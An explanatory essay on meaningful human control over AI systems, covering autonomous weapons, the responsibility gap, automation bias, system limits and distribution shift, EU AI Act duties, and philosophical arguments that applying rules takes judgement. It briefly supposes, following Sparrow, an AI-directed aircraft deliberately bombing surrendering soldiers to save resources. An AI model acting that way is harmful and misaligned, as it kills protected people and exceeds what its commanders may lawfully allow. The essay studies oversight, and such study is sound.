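# Meaningful human control over AI systems, and why applying their limits takes judgement

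## What is meaningful human control, and why was it demanded?

Meaningful human control is the demand that people keep enough control over an AI system to direct what it does and to answer for the results. Campaigners coined the phrase in 2013 for weapons that can find and attack targets on their own. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have since applied it to self-driving cars, surgical robots and AI systems in general. The phrase includes the word "meaningful" because a person can take part in a process, and even give final approval, without controlling it.

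Suppose a soldier presses a fire button whenever a lamp comes on to show that a computer's sensors have detected something that matches a target. She sees no picture of the target and knows nothing about what else is near it. The lamp and button come from *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a briefing paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons and the law. The gun doesn't fire unless she presses the button, but it would hit the same targets if the lamp were wired directly to it. She can't tell a good alert from a bad one, so her approval adds nothing except a person to blame. A bank clerk who has ten seconds to confirm a fraud alert, and sees a score but no reasons for it, is in much the same position.

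### How a learning system gets its behaviour

Part of the difficulty comes from how people now build these systems. In a conventional program, a programmer writes every instruction, and someone who can read the code can trace an error to a line. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples. To build one that spots cancer cells, developers collect microscope images labelled by pathologists and run them through a neural network, a large set of numbers (the weights) that turn an input into an output. At first the outputs are close to random. A training procedure compares each output with the correct label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, the network correctly labels most of the images, as well as new ones that resemble them.

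A neural network that recognises cancer cells has not been given a rule for what they look like, and often nobody could have written one. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explained why this makes the network hard to check. People can inspect and correct an older kind of AI program, built from explicit facts and rules, but they cannot read off what a neural network has stored or see what is missing. They can feed it test cases and watch what comes out. Researchers have since learned to interpret parts of some networks, but testing is still the main way to find out how one behaves, and a test covers only the cases that somebody thought to include.

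The people involved with such a system know different things. The provider supplies it and is usually a company that also writes its documentation. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital, and the operator is the person who works with it at the time, such as the doctor who reads its result. The provider knows, or ought to know, which images were used in training, and the doctor knows the patient, but neither necessarily knows what the other does. The patient bears the consequences and may know the least.

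### The responsibility gap

Matthias began from the ordinary principle that a person is fairly held responsible only for what she could control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. He argued that the operating manual determines who that person is for a machine, because the manufacturer uses it to specify how the device behaves in normal use and so hands control to the user. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because people don't expect candles to explode.

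A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its manufacturer cannot specify in advance everything it will do. Matthias imagined a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, estimates how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to pick its route. The vehicle drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and free of mistakes, and that the vehicle acted on data it had gathered after landing.

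Another of Matthias's cases is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. Its makers have tuned it to miss fewer cancers at the risk of more false alarms, and it wrongly diagnoses a healthy patient with cancer. An expert could check every result, but the system exists because no expert is available. Matthias concluded that in cases like these nobody has enough control to take responsibility fairly. He called this the responsibility gap, and he did not think giving up the machines was a realistic way to close it.

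Parts of Matthias's argument are weaker than others. He relied heavily on machines that keep learning while in use, but many systems now in service have fixed weights after training, so the provider can at least test the version it ships. He also made a large concession in a footnote, where he granted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky machine without a proper warning in the manual. If the provider discloses a risk and the buyer goes ahead anyway, somebody has made a choice. Matthias answered that an overall success rate guarantees nothing about a particular error and so cannot settle who is responsible for it. But surgeons and drivers answer for risks they knowingly take, even though they can't predict the particular accident either.

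In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied this reply to war and found that it fails. He imagined an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. If the programmers disclosed that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to those who sent it into battle anyway. And the more the machine learns and chooses for itself, the less responsible its makers are for what it does, much as parents are less responsible for children who have left home.

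That leaves the commanding officer and the machine. An officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepted that the same may be true for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But he thought the comparison fails once the weapon really picks its own targets, because the officer would then answer for choices she did not make. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way people take seriously, and he saw no prospect of that for the foreseeable future. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for a commander to control but don't understand enough to answer for what they do. He held that a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

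The argument depends on what "really picks" means. Sparrow left the nature of machine autonomy open and said that the autonomous weapons of his day were still comparable to other long-range weapons. Someone who doubts that any machine chooses in the stronger sense can still hold the officer responsible. An officer could also agree in advance to answer for whatever the weapon does, but would still lack control over it, so the unfairness that troubled Sparrow would remain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, add that criminal law usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so a tribunal may struggle to convict a person who lacked them. The alternative to finding someone to blame afterwards is to ensure beforehand that someone has enough control to be blamed fairly.

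### Where the phrase came from

Article 36 called for meaningful human control in April 2013. Its *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) announced that it was hosting the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and it published a paper on British policy the same day. Talk of "human control" over weapons was already common. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, finds the term in a 2010 statement by a group of experts and a 2012 United States defence directive, and credits Article 36 with the full phrase "meaningful human control".

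The word "meaningful" was a response to vague promises of human control. In March 2013 the British government told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based only on its own sensors as a small technical step, and considered this legal if the system properly assessed the legal principles. The two positions are compatible only if "human control" means very little. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), which shares a title with Sparrow's article, pointed out that a human always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of control in that sense excludes nothing. That June a minister defended the automatic modes of existing defensive weapons by telling the House of Commons that a person always has a part in setting the parameters, according to the transcript in Parallel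 Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013).

Article 36 wanted human control over each attack. The people planning and carrying out an attack would need to know what is in the target area, what the weapon will do there, why the system proposed that target and what the mission is for. An operator would have to start the attack through a positive action, and the people who assessed the information and acted on it would be accountable for the outcome. One approval could not cover several attacks if each required a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

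The reasoning is often given as two premises. Both appear in looser form in the November 2013 paper with the lamp and the button, and *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, numbers them. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that pressing a fire button on a computer's cue, without clarity or awareness, is not human control in any substantial sense. The first premise reports an opinion and excludes little on its own that states would defend, since Article 36 itself thought no state was likely to defend a weapon that roams about killing people at will. The second rules out the easiest way of satisfying the first. Article 36 (2015) summarised the argument for British members of parliament by saying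 that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to.

Neither premise specifies how much more is needed. This omission was partly deliberate. Article 36 (2016) described the phrase as a way to structure a debate, not as its conclusion. UNIDIR thought a precise definition might be unnecessary because the law of war already relies on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". The drawback is that two governments can both endorse meaningful human control while disagreeing about nearly every actual weapon.

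### In, on and out of the loop

An older set of terms describes the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves or stops its actions once it is running. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher trace a lively legal debate over this last arrangement to a report against killer robots that Human Rights Watch published in November 2012.

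These terms describe a person's position but not the quality of her control. The soldier at the lamp is in the loop. A commander who fires a sensor-fused shell, a weapon that Article 36 also discusses, is out of the loop in the last stage, when the shell searches a set area for a signal such as the heat of a vehicle's engine and strikes the first object that matches. She has no say over which object that is. But if she has chosen a small area, knows what is in it, and the shell searches only briefly, she may well have more control over the outcome than the soldier.

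Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give several reasons why a person's presence is not enough. The person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters more morally. In Sparrow's example, a fighter pilot decides whether to shoot, but a computer has already sorted the objects on her screen into friends and foes. A person may also lack information or options, be unable to respond properly in the circumstances despite having them, or misjudge what the system can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose that the system should respond to the relevant human reasons and facts (tracking) and that someone who properly understands it should be responsible for what it does (tracing).

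Even a well-informed reviewer may accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross that does not state the committee's official position, connects this bias with the quick, automatic reasoning people use for routine events. Such reasoning smooths over ambiguity and overlooks missing evidence. People save slower deliberation for unusual events, but a computer's ready answer encourages the quick kind, even in people whose whole job is to review that answer. Speed makes matters worse, since some ship-mounted defensive guns fire within seconds of detecting a threat. The post expresses doubt that people can keep moral control over AI weapons at all, but it says training and experience with a particular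 system might overcome the bias, so experiments could partly test its pessimism.

### What the phrase leaves open

Each word in "meaningful human control" has more than one reading. "Meaningful" usually describes the quality of the control, as in the second premise, but it could equally describe the person. For example, a sober, attentive adult with no medical training can't usefully check software that reads X-rays, however much time she has. Or it could describe the things people should keep control of, such as judging what makes a good job candidate, even if they hand other tasks over to machines.

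The "human" in meaningful human control could refer to several people or groups. The operator is the most obvious, but before the operator starts work, the provider has chosen the training data and the deployer has chosen the setting, and a legislature could have banned the use altogether. People affected by the system have a claim too. A cyclist who used to catch a driver's eye before crossing cannot do so with a self-driving car, and has lost some control over her own safety. "Human" might even describe a style of control, so that a machine that weighed moral reasons as people do would qualify with nobody present, though this is probably not what the campaigners meant.

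Calls for meaningful human control also need to specify what humans should control. Article 36 meant individual attacks, while Human Rights Watch (2016) wrote of weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. UNIDIR noticed early on that people were leaving out what was to be controlled and urged them to name it. The choice has practical effects. For example, a navy that has thoroughly tested a missile-defence gun and decides when to switch it on controls the weapon but not each shot. Outside war, humans could control the data a system learns from, the inputs it receives, what its outputs may trigger or where people may use it.

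Most of these readings require the person to know where the system works and where it doesn't. UNIDIR held that control depends first on knowledge of the weapon, combined with knowledge of the situation. Roff and Moyes wanted technology that behaves predictably within understood parameters, and guidance on the contexts in which people may use it. Such guidance helps. A doctor using a skin-cancer system, for example, has more control if she has read the provider's warning that the system was trained on few images of dark skin. But the provider wrote that warning without seeing her next patient, whose skin is neither very light nor very dark. She has to decide whether the warning covers him and, if it does, what caution would mean.

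The commander with the sensor-fused shell is no better off. She can know exactly which heat signature triggers it, but Article 36 observed that a tractor, lorry or school bus might match that signature. Even a military vehicle may be a lawful target at one time and place and not at another. If control depends on knowing a system's limits, who or what decides how those limits apply in each case?

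## What are an AI system's limits, and who states them?

A limit is a boundary on where, how or for what purpose a system works or may be used. Engineers, regulators and moral philosophers don't all mean the same thing by the limits of an AI system. Suppose, for example, that a hospital buys software that marks chest X-rays that may show pneumonia, so that a doctor reads them first. The provider's instructions describe the tool as "validated on adults, with images from fixed scanners". The provider validated it by running it on X-rays whose diagnosis doctors had already established and counting its mistakes.

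Patients who are too ill to leave their beds can't go to the room with the fixed scanner, so staff wheel a portable one to them. In a bedside picture, the beam usually passes through the patient from front to back instead of from back to front, which makes the heart look larger, and the patient may be slumped or lying flat. A radiologist makes allowances for this, but nobody has tested whether the tool still works on bedside pictures.

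### Five kinds of limit

The X-ray tool cannot do some things reliably, whether or not anyone has noticed. For example, it might often miss pneumonia in the part of the lung behind the heart. The phrase about adults and fixed scanners instead describes the conditions in which the provider tested the tool. It may work well on a ten-year-old or on a bedside X-ray, but the hospital has no evidence either way.

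The tool also has an intended purpose, which is the use the provider supplies it for. Here, that is to set the order in which a doctor reads X-rays. A hospital that sent patients home because the tool had marked nothing would be using it for a different purpose, even if every X-ray came from an adult on a fixed scanner.

Permission is a separate matter. A regulator may allow the provider to sell the tool only to hospitals, and a hospital's managers may forbid its use when no radiologist is on duty. A provider may also forbid some uses in its contract, and the AI company Anthropic and the US government argued over restrictions of this kind. Some uses may be wrong even though the tool would work and the law would allow them, such as an insurance company running it over old X-rays to find customers to drop.

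People who confuse these limits may wrongly conclude that a tool fails on children because nobody has tested it on them, or that a use is decent because a regulator permits it. The remedies also differ. More testing could settle whether the tool works on children, but it can't settle whether the insurer should drop its customers.

### Distribution shift

Test conditions matter because of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Suppose a network is trained to detect pneumonia, and most of the pneumonia cases in its training images came from one hospital, whose scanner prints a small letter in the corner of each image. The network can reduce its errors by relying on the letter, and nothing in the training procedure checks whether it relies on what a doctor would call a sign of pneumonia. If it does rely on the letter,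 it will do well on test images from the same hospital and badly on images from elsewhere.

A tool can mislead people after a shift in the patients it is used on, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it marks 90% of the X-rays that show pneumonia and 10% of those that don't. If 500 of 1,000 test patients have pneumonia, it marks 450 of them and 50 of the others, so nine marks in ten are right. If a clinic then uses it to screen 1,000 people, of whom only 10 have pneumonia, it marks 9 of the 10 and 99 of the other 990, so only one mark in twelve is right. A doctor who trusts the marks as much as the test results suggested will be wrong about most of the marked patients.

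A provider can warn the hospital about the shifts it knows of, but it may not know of them all. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, counts any use of a system outside its training conditions as a kind of bias. It adds that even developers may not know which biases a system has picked up, and that users, who are generally different people, are even less likely to know. The society wants developers to tell users about any known limitation and also to be liable for how their systems perform. Liability matters because a provider that only had to disclose known limitations could test less and so have fewer to disclose.

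Changes made by others can also alter the data a system receives. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hospital that links AI systems from several companies. One estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and raises the alarm sooner for those with a high risk score. The risk score's provider then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. But the same score now describes a different kind of patient, and the ward system may receive scores outside the range on which its own provider validated it. Its alarms may get worse although nobody has changed it, and its provider may have no way of knowing.

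Some conditions are hard to test in advance. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, says that companies did most of their testing of self-driving cars in sunny California and Arizona, and that the cars then had trouble with things like broken traffic lights and pigeons on the road. His examples date from the early 2020s. He suspects that the gap between testing and use is wider for weapons, because armies test them in peacetime and war destroys the stable conditions AI depends on. But he also cites reports that Ukraine has used drones in an autonomous attack mode, so doubts about testing don't necessarily keep a system out of use.

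### Writing the limits down

Carmakers state the limits of an automated driving system as an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they designed it to work. Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT, for example, drives the car while the driver stays behind the wheel, ready to take over when prompted. The *DRIVE PILOT First Responder Interaction Plan* gave the system's American conditions as of 2024. The driver could activate it only on "pre-approved California and Nevada highways" with at least two lanes in each direction and no traffic lights or level crossings. It also required "moderate to heavy traffic jam situations" at 40 miles per hour or less, and "daytime and sufficient weather conditions", which excluded heavy rain, low temperatures and heavy fog.

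A computer can easily check a speed or a position on a map. It is harder to check for "sufficient" weather, because engineers had to decide how much rain counts as heavy before software could apply the limit.

This list also mixes different kinds of limit. The speed and weather limits concern what the system could do, but using it in California also required permission. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued a permit that covered highways in daylight at up to 40 miles per hour and excluded city streets, construction zones and flooded roads. A highway in a third state might have suited the system just as well, but the driver couldn't have used it there.

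The European Union's AI Act requires a broader document. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that employers use for hiring, must supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what these must contain. For the X-ray tool, they would have to give its intended purpose, its accuracy and the metric the provider used, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that might affect that accuracy. They would have to describe known or foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Where appropriate, they would also cover how well the tool performs on particular groups of people and what input data it needs. The instructions must also describe the measures for human oversight covered by Article 14.

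By this standard, "validated on adults, with images from fixed scanners" is too little information. The hospital would want to know whether the provider tested the tool on children and found it unreliable, or never tested it on them, and better instructions would include this. But no law can make a provider disclose a failure it hasn't discovered, and Article 13 requires providers to state only known or foreseeable circumstances.

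The Act's definition of "intended purpose" covers the context and conditions of use that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documents and sales material, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider therefore can't easily restrict its tool to adults in the instructions while its sales staff recommend it for children's wards. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that lawmakers did not change this wording when they amended the Act in July 2026.

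The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The later date applies to AI medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The X-ray tool's provider may end up with fewer duties than the Act now lists, because the amendments in Osborne Clarke's text let the Commission limit some of them, including those in Article 13, if product law already protects people at least as well.

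Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, publish a different sort of document called a system card, which typically describes how they tested a new model, what went wrong and what safeguards they added. A reader might learn that the model sometimes makes up facts. But the developer can't write instructions as specific as those for the X-ray tool, because it doesn't know whether the next user will write a poem or sort job applications. Schnurr notes a similar problem in the AI Act, under which people judge changes to a high-risk system against an initial assessment for a defined purpose. General-purpose systems usually have no such assessment. The reader of a system card therefore has to work out what the test results mean for a task the developer may never have considered.

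### What a system can do and what it ought to do

Engineers who draw up an operational design domain usually ask where a system can work safely, not whether anyone should use it there. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose a moral operational design domain that covers both what a system can do and what it ought to do. They give the example of a hammer, which a person can use to injure somebody but ought to use for nails. Nobody needs to write this limit on the hammer, and if someone attacks a neighbour with one, the attacker is to blame, not the manufacturer. Even for a hammer, they claim only that using it as a weapon is wrong "in most cases", and self-defence is an obvious exception.

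Common sense is less helpful with AI systems. In another of the paper's examples, software scores recorded job interviews by analysing candidates' facial expressions, words and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on interviews with current employees and on those employees' performance reviews. The employer may hope to reduce discrimination or attract more applicants, while candidates may want to decide for themselves how they come across. The software could predict performance reviews accurately and still be something no employer should use.

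Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to start by describing the setting in which people will use the system. The designers would then find out which moral reasons matter there, for example by studying past cases and holding interviews and workshops, before building in constraints. Aviation already uses some kinds of constraint. Geofencing keeps a drone out of a given area, and flight envelope protection prevents a pilot from steering an aircraft outside its operating limits.

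Moral constraints are harder to build. Designers could try to guarantee that bad outcomes stay below some probability, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that such guarantees might not hold in the real world. They expect the moral boundary to remain blurred because people disagree about morality and can't put numbers on much of it. They conclude that people, not AI systems, should decide whether and when to depart from it, and may also decide not to use a system at all.

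The blurred boundary shows that somebody or something has to judge, but concluding that people should do it needs a further reason. Their reason is that only humans can be responsible, which they state without much argument. A practical worry is that the designers who write the moral domain will often work for the provider, which has a motive to draw the boundary generously if it wants to sell its system.

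### Who may redraw a limit?

In the simplest case, the provider extends a limit and a regulator checks the result. Mercedes-Benz says that when it first offered DRIVE PILOT in Germany, the system could drive at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic on suitable stretches of motorway. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the company later developed a version that could reach 95 km/h under certain conditions, and that the Federal Motor Transport Authority certified it. A driver could not have made this change, even if she knew the car and the road well.

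Doctors have more freedom with medicines. A regulator reviews a drug's trials and approves it for particular illnesses and patients, but in many countries a doctor may prescribe it for others. Such off-label prescribing is common for children because companies have tested many drugs only on adults. The doctor relies on the available evidence and her knowledge of the patient. She is responsible for the decision but does not take on the manufacturer's duty to run trials.

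The AI Act gives deployers less discretion. They must take steps to use a high-risk system according to its instructions, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out. But if they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers must therefore sometimes apply narrower limits than the instructions do. If they widen the limits far enough, the law may treat them as the provider.

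The European Commission's *Article 25* page describes two ways this can happen through a change to a system or its purpose. A company may change the intended purpose of a system that is not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk. Schnurr's clearest example is a company that builds a tool on top of a chatbot to rank job applicants by their CVs. Alternatively, a deployer may substantially modify a system that is already high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act or its intended purpose. In both cases the company has to show that the system meets the requirements, as if it had put the system on the market itself.

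The original provider must help the new provider. Since the July 2026 amendments, this includes passing on known limitations and failure modes where relevant, and giving access for testing. But the duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could say this in its terms, and a company that built a high-risk tool on the chatbot anyway would lose this help. Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of an AI model or system used in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. But a company that has ignored a supplier's terms may find it hard to get such an agreement.

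It is often hard to tell whether a change counts as substantial. Schnurr describes a retailer whose software ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, gives it their attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the software to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications, or lowers the cut-off score on a settings page the vendor supplied. It also depends on how broadly the provider defined its initial assessment, because a change the provider planned for does not count.

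General-purpose systems raise the same difficulty. Personnel staff might ask a chatbot to summarise CVs and compare candidates' skills, but still rank the candidates themselves. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes their employer a provider, and he warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. Apple and Microsoft were among the supporters of the series he wrote for, and such companies have an interest in where the threshold falls. Still, the doubtful cases come from the wording of the law, and he expects that official guidance would make them more predictable, but that each would still need judgement.

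The X-ray tool is a doubtful case of this kind. Suppose the hospital starts using it on bedside pictures after the Act's duties have taken effect. The tool is already high-risk, so the hospital does not become a provider under the rule about systems that become high-risk. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change to the system, and the hospital has not changed the software, so it may not have become a provider that way either. It may only have departed from the instructions, and even that depends on whether "validated on adults, with images from fixed scanners" is a condition of use or a report of what the provider tested.

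A doctor who uses the tool for one bedridden patient, knowing that nobody has tested it on bedside pictures, is doing much the same as when she gives a child a drug tested only on adults. She can give the result less weight, and she is responsible for what she decides. But a hospital that runs every bedside picture through the tool has decided in advance for thousands of patients, and it seems fair to expect the sort of testing that a provider would do. Someone has to decide when occasional exceptions have become a new use.

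## Why can a written limit not apply itself?

The hospital might hope to avoid such decisions by asking the provider for a better document. If "validated on adults, with images from fixed scanners" leaves doubts, the provider could define an adult, list the scanners and add instructions for borderline patients. Better documents do help. But philosophers and lawyers have long argued that no document can settle every case, however carefully its authors write it. The argument has five steps:

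1. People state a limit in general terms, because they write it before they know the cases.
2. Some cases have features that those terms do not settle.
3. People can write a further rule for applying the limit to such cases. But they have to state that rule in general terms too, so it will also meet cases that it does not settle.
4. Nobody can go on adding rules for ever. At some point, someone or something applies a rule without a further rule for how to apply it.
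5. Judgement means deciding whether and how a general statement applies to a particular case when no further rule settles it. So applying a written limit sometimes takes judgement.

### A rule for applying rules

The claim that a further rule has the same difficulty goes back at least to Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). In the part called *The Analytic of Principles*, Kant distinguished the understanding, which supplies rules, from judgement, the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule. He argued that logic cannot teach this ability, because instructions for telling which cases fall under a rule would themselves be a rule, and following them would take judgement. He concluded that judgement is a talent, a kind of "mother-wit", which people can practise but cannot learn from instruction.

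Kant wrote that a doctor, a judge or a ruler may know many excellent rules, well enough to teach them, and still go wrong in applying them. A new doctor, for example, may be able to recite the X-ray tool's instructions and still not notice that they don't fit the patient in front of her. One possible cause is a lack of natural ability, which Kant thought nobody could remedy. The other is too little practice with examples and real cases, which a hospital can help to correct. Kant thought examples sharpen judgement, but he also warned that they rarely match a rule exactly, and that people who rely on them may come to use rules as formulas without grasping the principle.

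He also made an exception for a few very basic concepts, such as cause, because he thought philosophy could specify in advance the cases to which they apply. This exception does not cover concepts like "adult" and "fixed scanner".

*Philosophical Investigations* (1953), by Wittgenstein, describes a rule that seems to leave no room for interpretation. A teacher trains a pupil to write out series of numbers and tests him on numbers up to 1000. The teacher then tells him to continue the series "add 2" beyond 1000, and the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Perhaps he naturally takes the order to mean "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Everything he did in training fits his reading as well as the teacher's. Wittgenstein wrote that "any interpretation still hangs in the air along with what it interprets".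 Even if the teacher explains that he meant the next number but one, the pupil still has to apply that explanation beyond 1000.

A real pupil is unlikely to make this mistake, but machine-learning systems make similar ones. For example, the network that relied on a letter in the corner of the X-rays had found a pattern that fitted its training images but was not the one its developers intended.

### Cases that the words leave open

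Doubts about rules usually start with an ordinary word. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher Hart (1958) imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart said the word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Logic can't settle whether a toy car counts as a vehicle, only what follows if it does. Hart claimed less than Kant, who held that every use of a rule takes judgement. For Hart, a judge faces a real choice only in the penumbra.

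Hart also described a judge who tries to escape the choice with a further rule. The judge picks out three features of an ordinary car: people normally use it on land, it can carry a person, and it propels itself. If he treats these features as the definition of a vehicle in every context, he has to ban an electric toy car and let in bicycles, whatever the purpose of the park rule. He chose these features and could have chosen others, so logic did not force this result on him, though he may believe it did.

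The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in *Verifiability* (1945) that even a word nobody has doubts about may one day have to be applied to something nobody imagined. Suppose that an animal looks and behaves like a cat, then grows to a gigantic size. No definition of "cat" settles whether it was one, because nobody thought to include such a case. Waismann called this feature of words their open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. Engineers can make "heavy rain" less vague by specifying millimetres per hour, but they cannot remove open texture this way, because they cannot list possibilities that have not occurred to them.

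### Cases that the words get wrong

Sometimes the words do settle a case, but give the wrong result. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that law has to be general, and that on some matters no general statement is right every time. Lawmakers go by what usually happens, knowing that they will sometimes be wrong, and he blamed neither them nor the law for this. When the law is wrong about a case, he thought it right to correct it by deciding as the lawmaker would have if present. He called this equity, and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

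Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, used such cases to attack Hart's idea of a settled core. He asked whether the rule against vehicles in the park would keep out a working military truck that some patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. He also imagined a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who is asleep upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Fuller asked whether a judge who released the passenger and fined the other man would be unfaithful to the law. He plainly thought not, since the law was aimed at people who use the station as a bedroom.

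Fuller argues that people find a rule easy to apply only when they already understand its purpose. The park rule might protect quiet or protect pedestrians from injury. A noisy car has to stay out in either case, so nobody asks which purpose the rule has.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, replied that Fuller's explanation undermined his own example. The truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule applied. Words must have some meaning before anyone knows the particular case, because people can understand sentences they have never heard. Schauer therefore takes Fuller's examples to show that a rule's words can conflict with its purpose or with good sense. He considers the station the better example because the passenger really is asleep.

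The dispute is still open. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work, began Schauer's article convinced that Hart was right and finished it thinking that Fuller was. Whichever view is right, a hospital needs someone to exercise judgement. That person has to decide whether to follow the words of a limit when they conflict with its purpose, if Schauer is right, or work out the purpose even to know what the words cover, if Fuller is.

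### Three patients

Suppose a girl of 17 with the build of an adult comes to the hospital with the X-ray tool. In many countries the law counts her as a child, so on that definition she falls outside "adults". But the provider may have left children out because their chests look different on an X-ray, and hers doesn't. Or it may have left them out because it had trouble getting permission to use their images, in which case the limit has more to do with permission than anatomy. Or a regulator may have cleared the tool only for patients over 18, in which case her build doesn't affect whether the hospital may use it on her.

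The hospital could add a rule that anyone over 16 with an adult build counts as an adult, but a doctor would then have to decide who has an adult build. Replacing "adult build" with a minimum weight would leave very little to decide, but weight is a poor guide to what a chest looks like on an X-ray, and the rule would let in some patients whom the hospital meant to keep out. Exact rules therefore somewhat weaken the third step of the argument, because they can leave almost no cases open. But they do this partly by wrongly deciding cases that a vaguer rule would leave open.

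Another patient is too ill to leave his bed, and staff take his picture with a portable scanner of the same make as the fixed one. The words "fixed scanners" exclude this picture. A salesman might say that the two machines share a detector and produce the same kind of image. If the provider specified fixed scanners because of how they process images, that would be a good reason to trust the tool. If the provider was worried about the direction of the beam and the patient's posture, the make of the scanner doesn't matter. Like Wittgenstein's pupil, the salesman has found a real similarity, but someone still has to decide which similarity matters. The wording can also allow pictures that it should exclude. A patient who can't stand may sit in a wheelchair in front of the fixed scanner, and staff may take the picture from front to back, much as they would at the bedside.

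The last patient is a 60-year-old man who stands in front of the fixed scanner in the usual way. Every word of the limit fits him, but he has a new kind of implant that no document mentions, and it shows up as a bright shape over the lower part of his left lung. In the other two cases, a word such as "adult" or "fixed" gives the doctor a reason to stop and think. Here she has to notice the implant herself and ask whether the provider ever tested the tool on anything like it.

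The provider could later add "without implants". This would exclude people with ordinary pacemakers, some of whom may have been among the test patients, and it would not cover the next unforeseen device or operation. The doctor can ask, as Aristotle would, what the provider would have written if it had known about this case. She can also phone the provider, though probably not before she has to treat the patient.

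### Most cases are easy

These patients may give a misleading picture of the hospital's work, because most of the people it X-rays are clearly adults in front of a fixed scanner, and nobody hesitates over them. Wittgenstein's own work also offers an objection to the argument here, since he went on to reject the conclusion that his pupil seems to support. He pointed out that if every action could fit a rule on some interpretation, every action could also conflict with it, and there would be no such thing as following or breaking a rule. In *Philosophical Investigations* he blamed the assumption that understanding a rule always means interpreting it, that is, replacing it with other words. *The Paradox in PU § 201*, an essay on this passage, treats that assumption as the idea he was arguing against.

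Wittgenstein held that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp in what they do. A walker follows a signpost because she has learned to react to signposts in a certain way and because there is a custom of using them. If someone keeps asking her to justify this, she eventually runs out of reasons and can only reply that this is what she does. Wittgenstein wrote that he follows a rule "blindly", without choosing.

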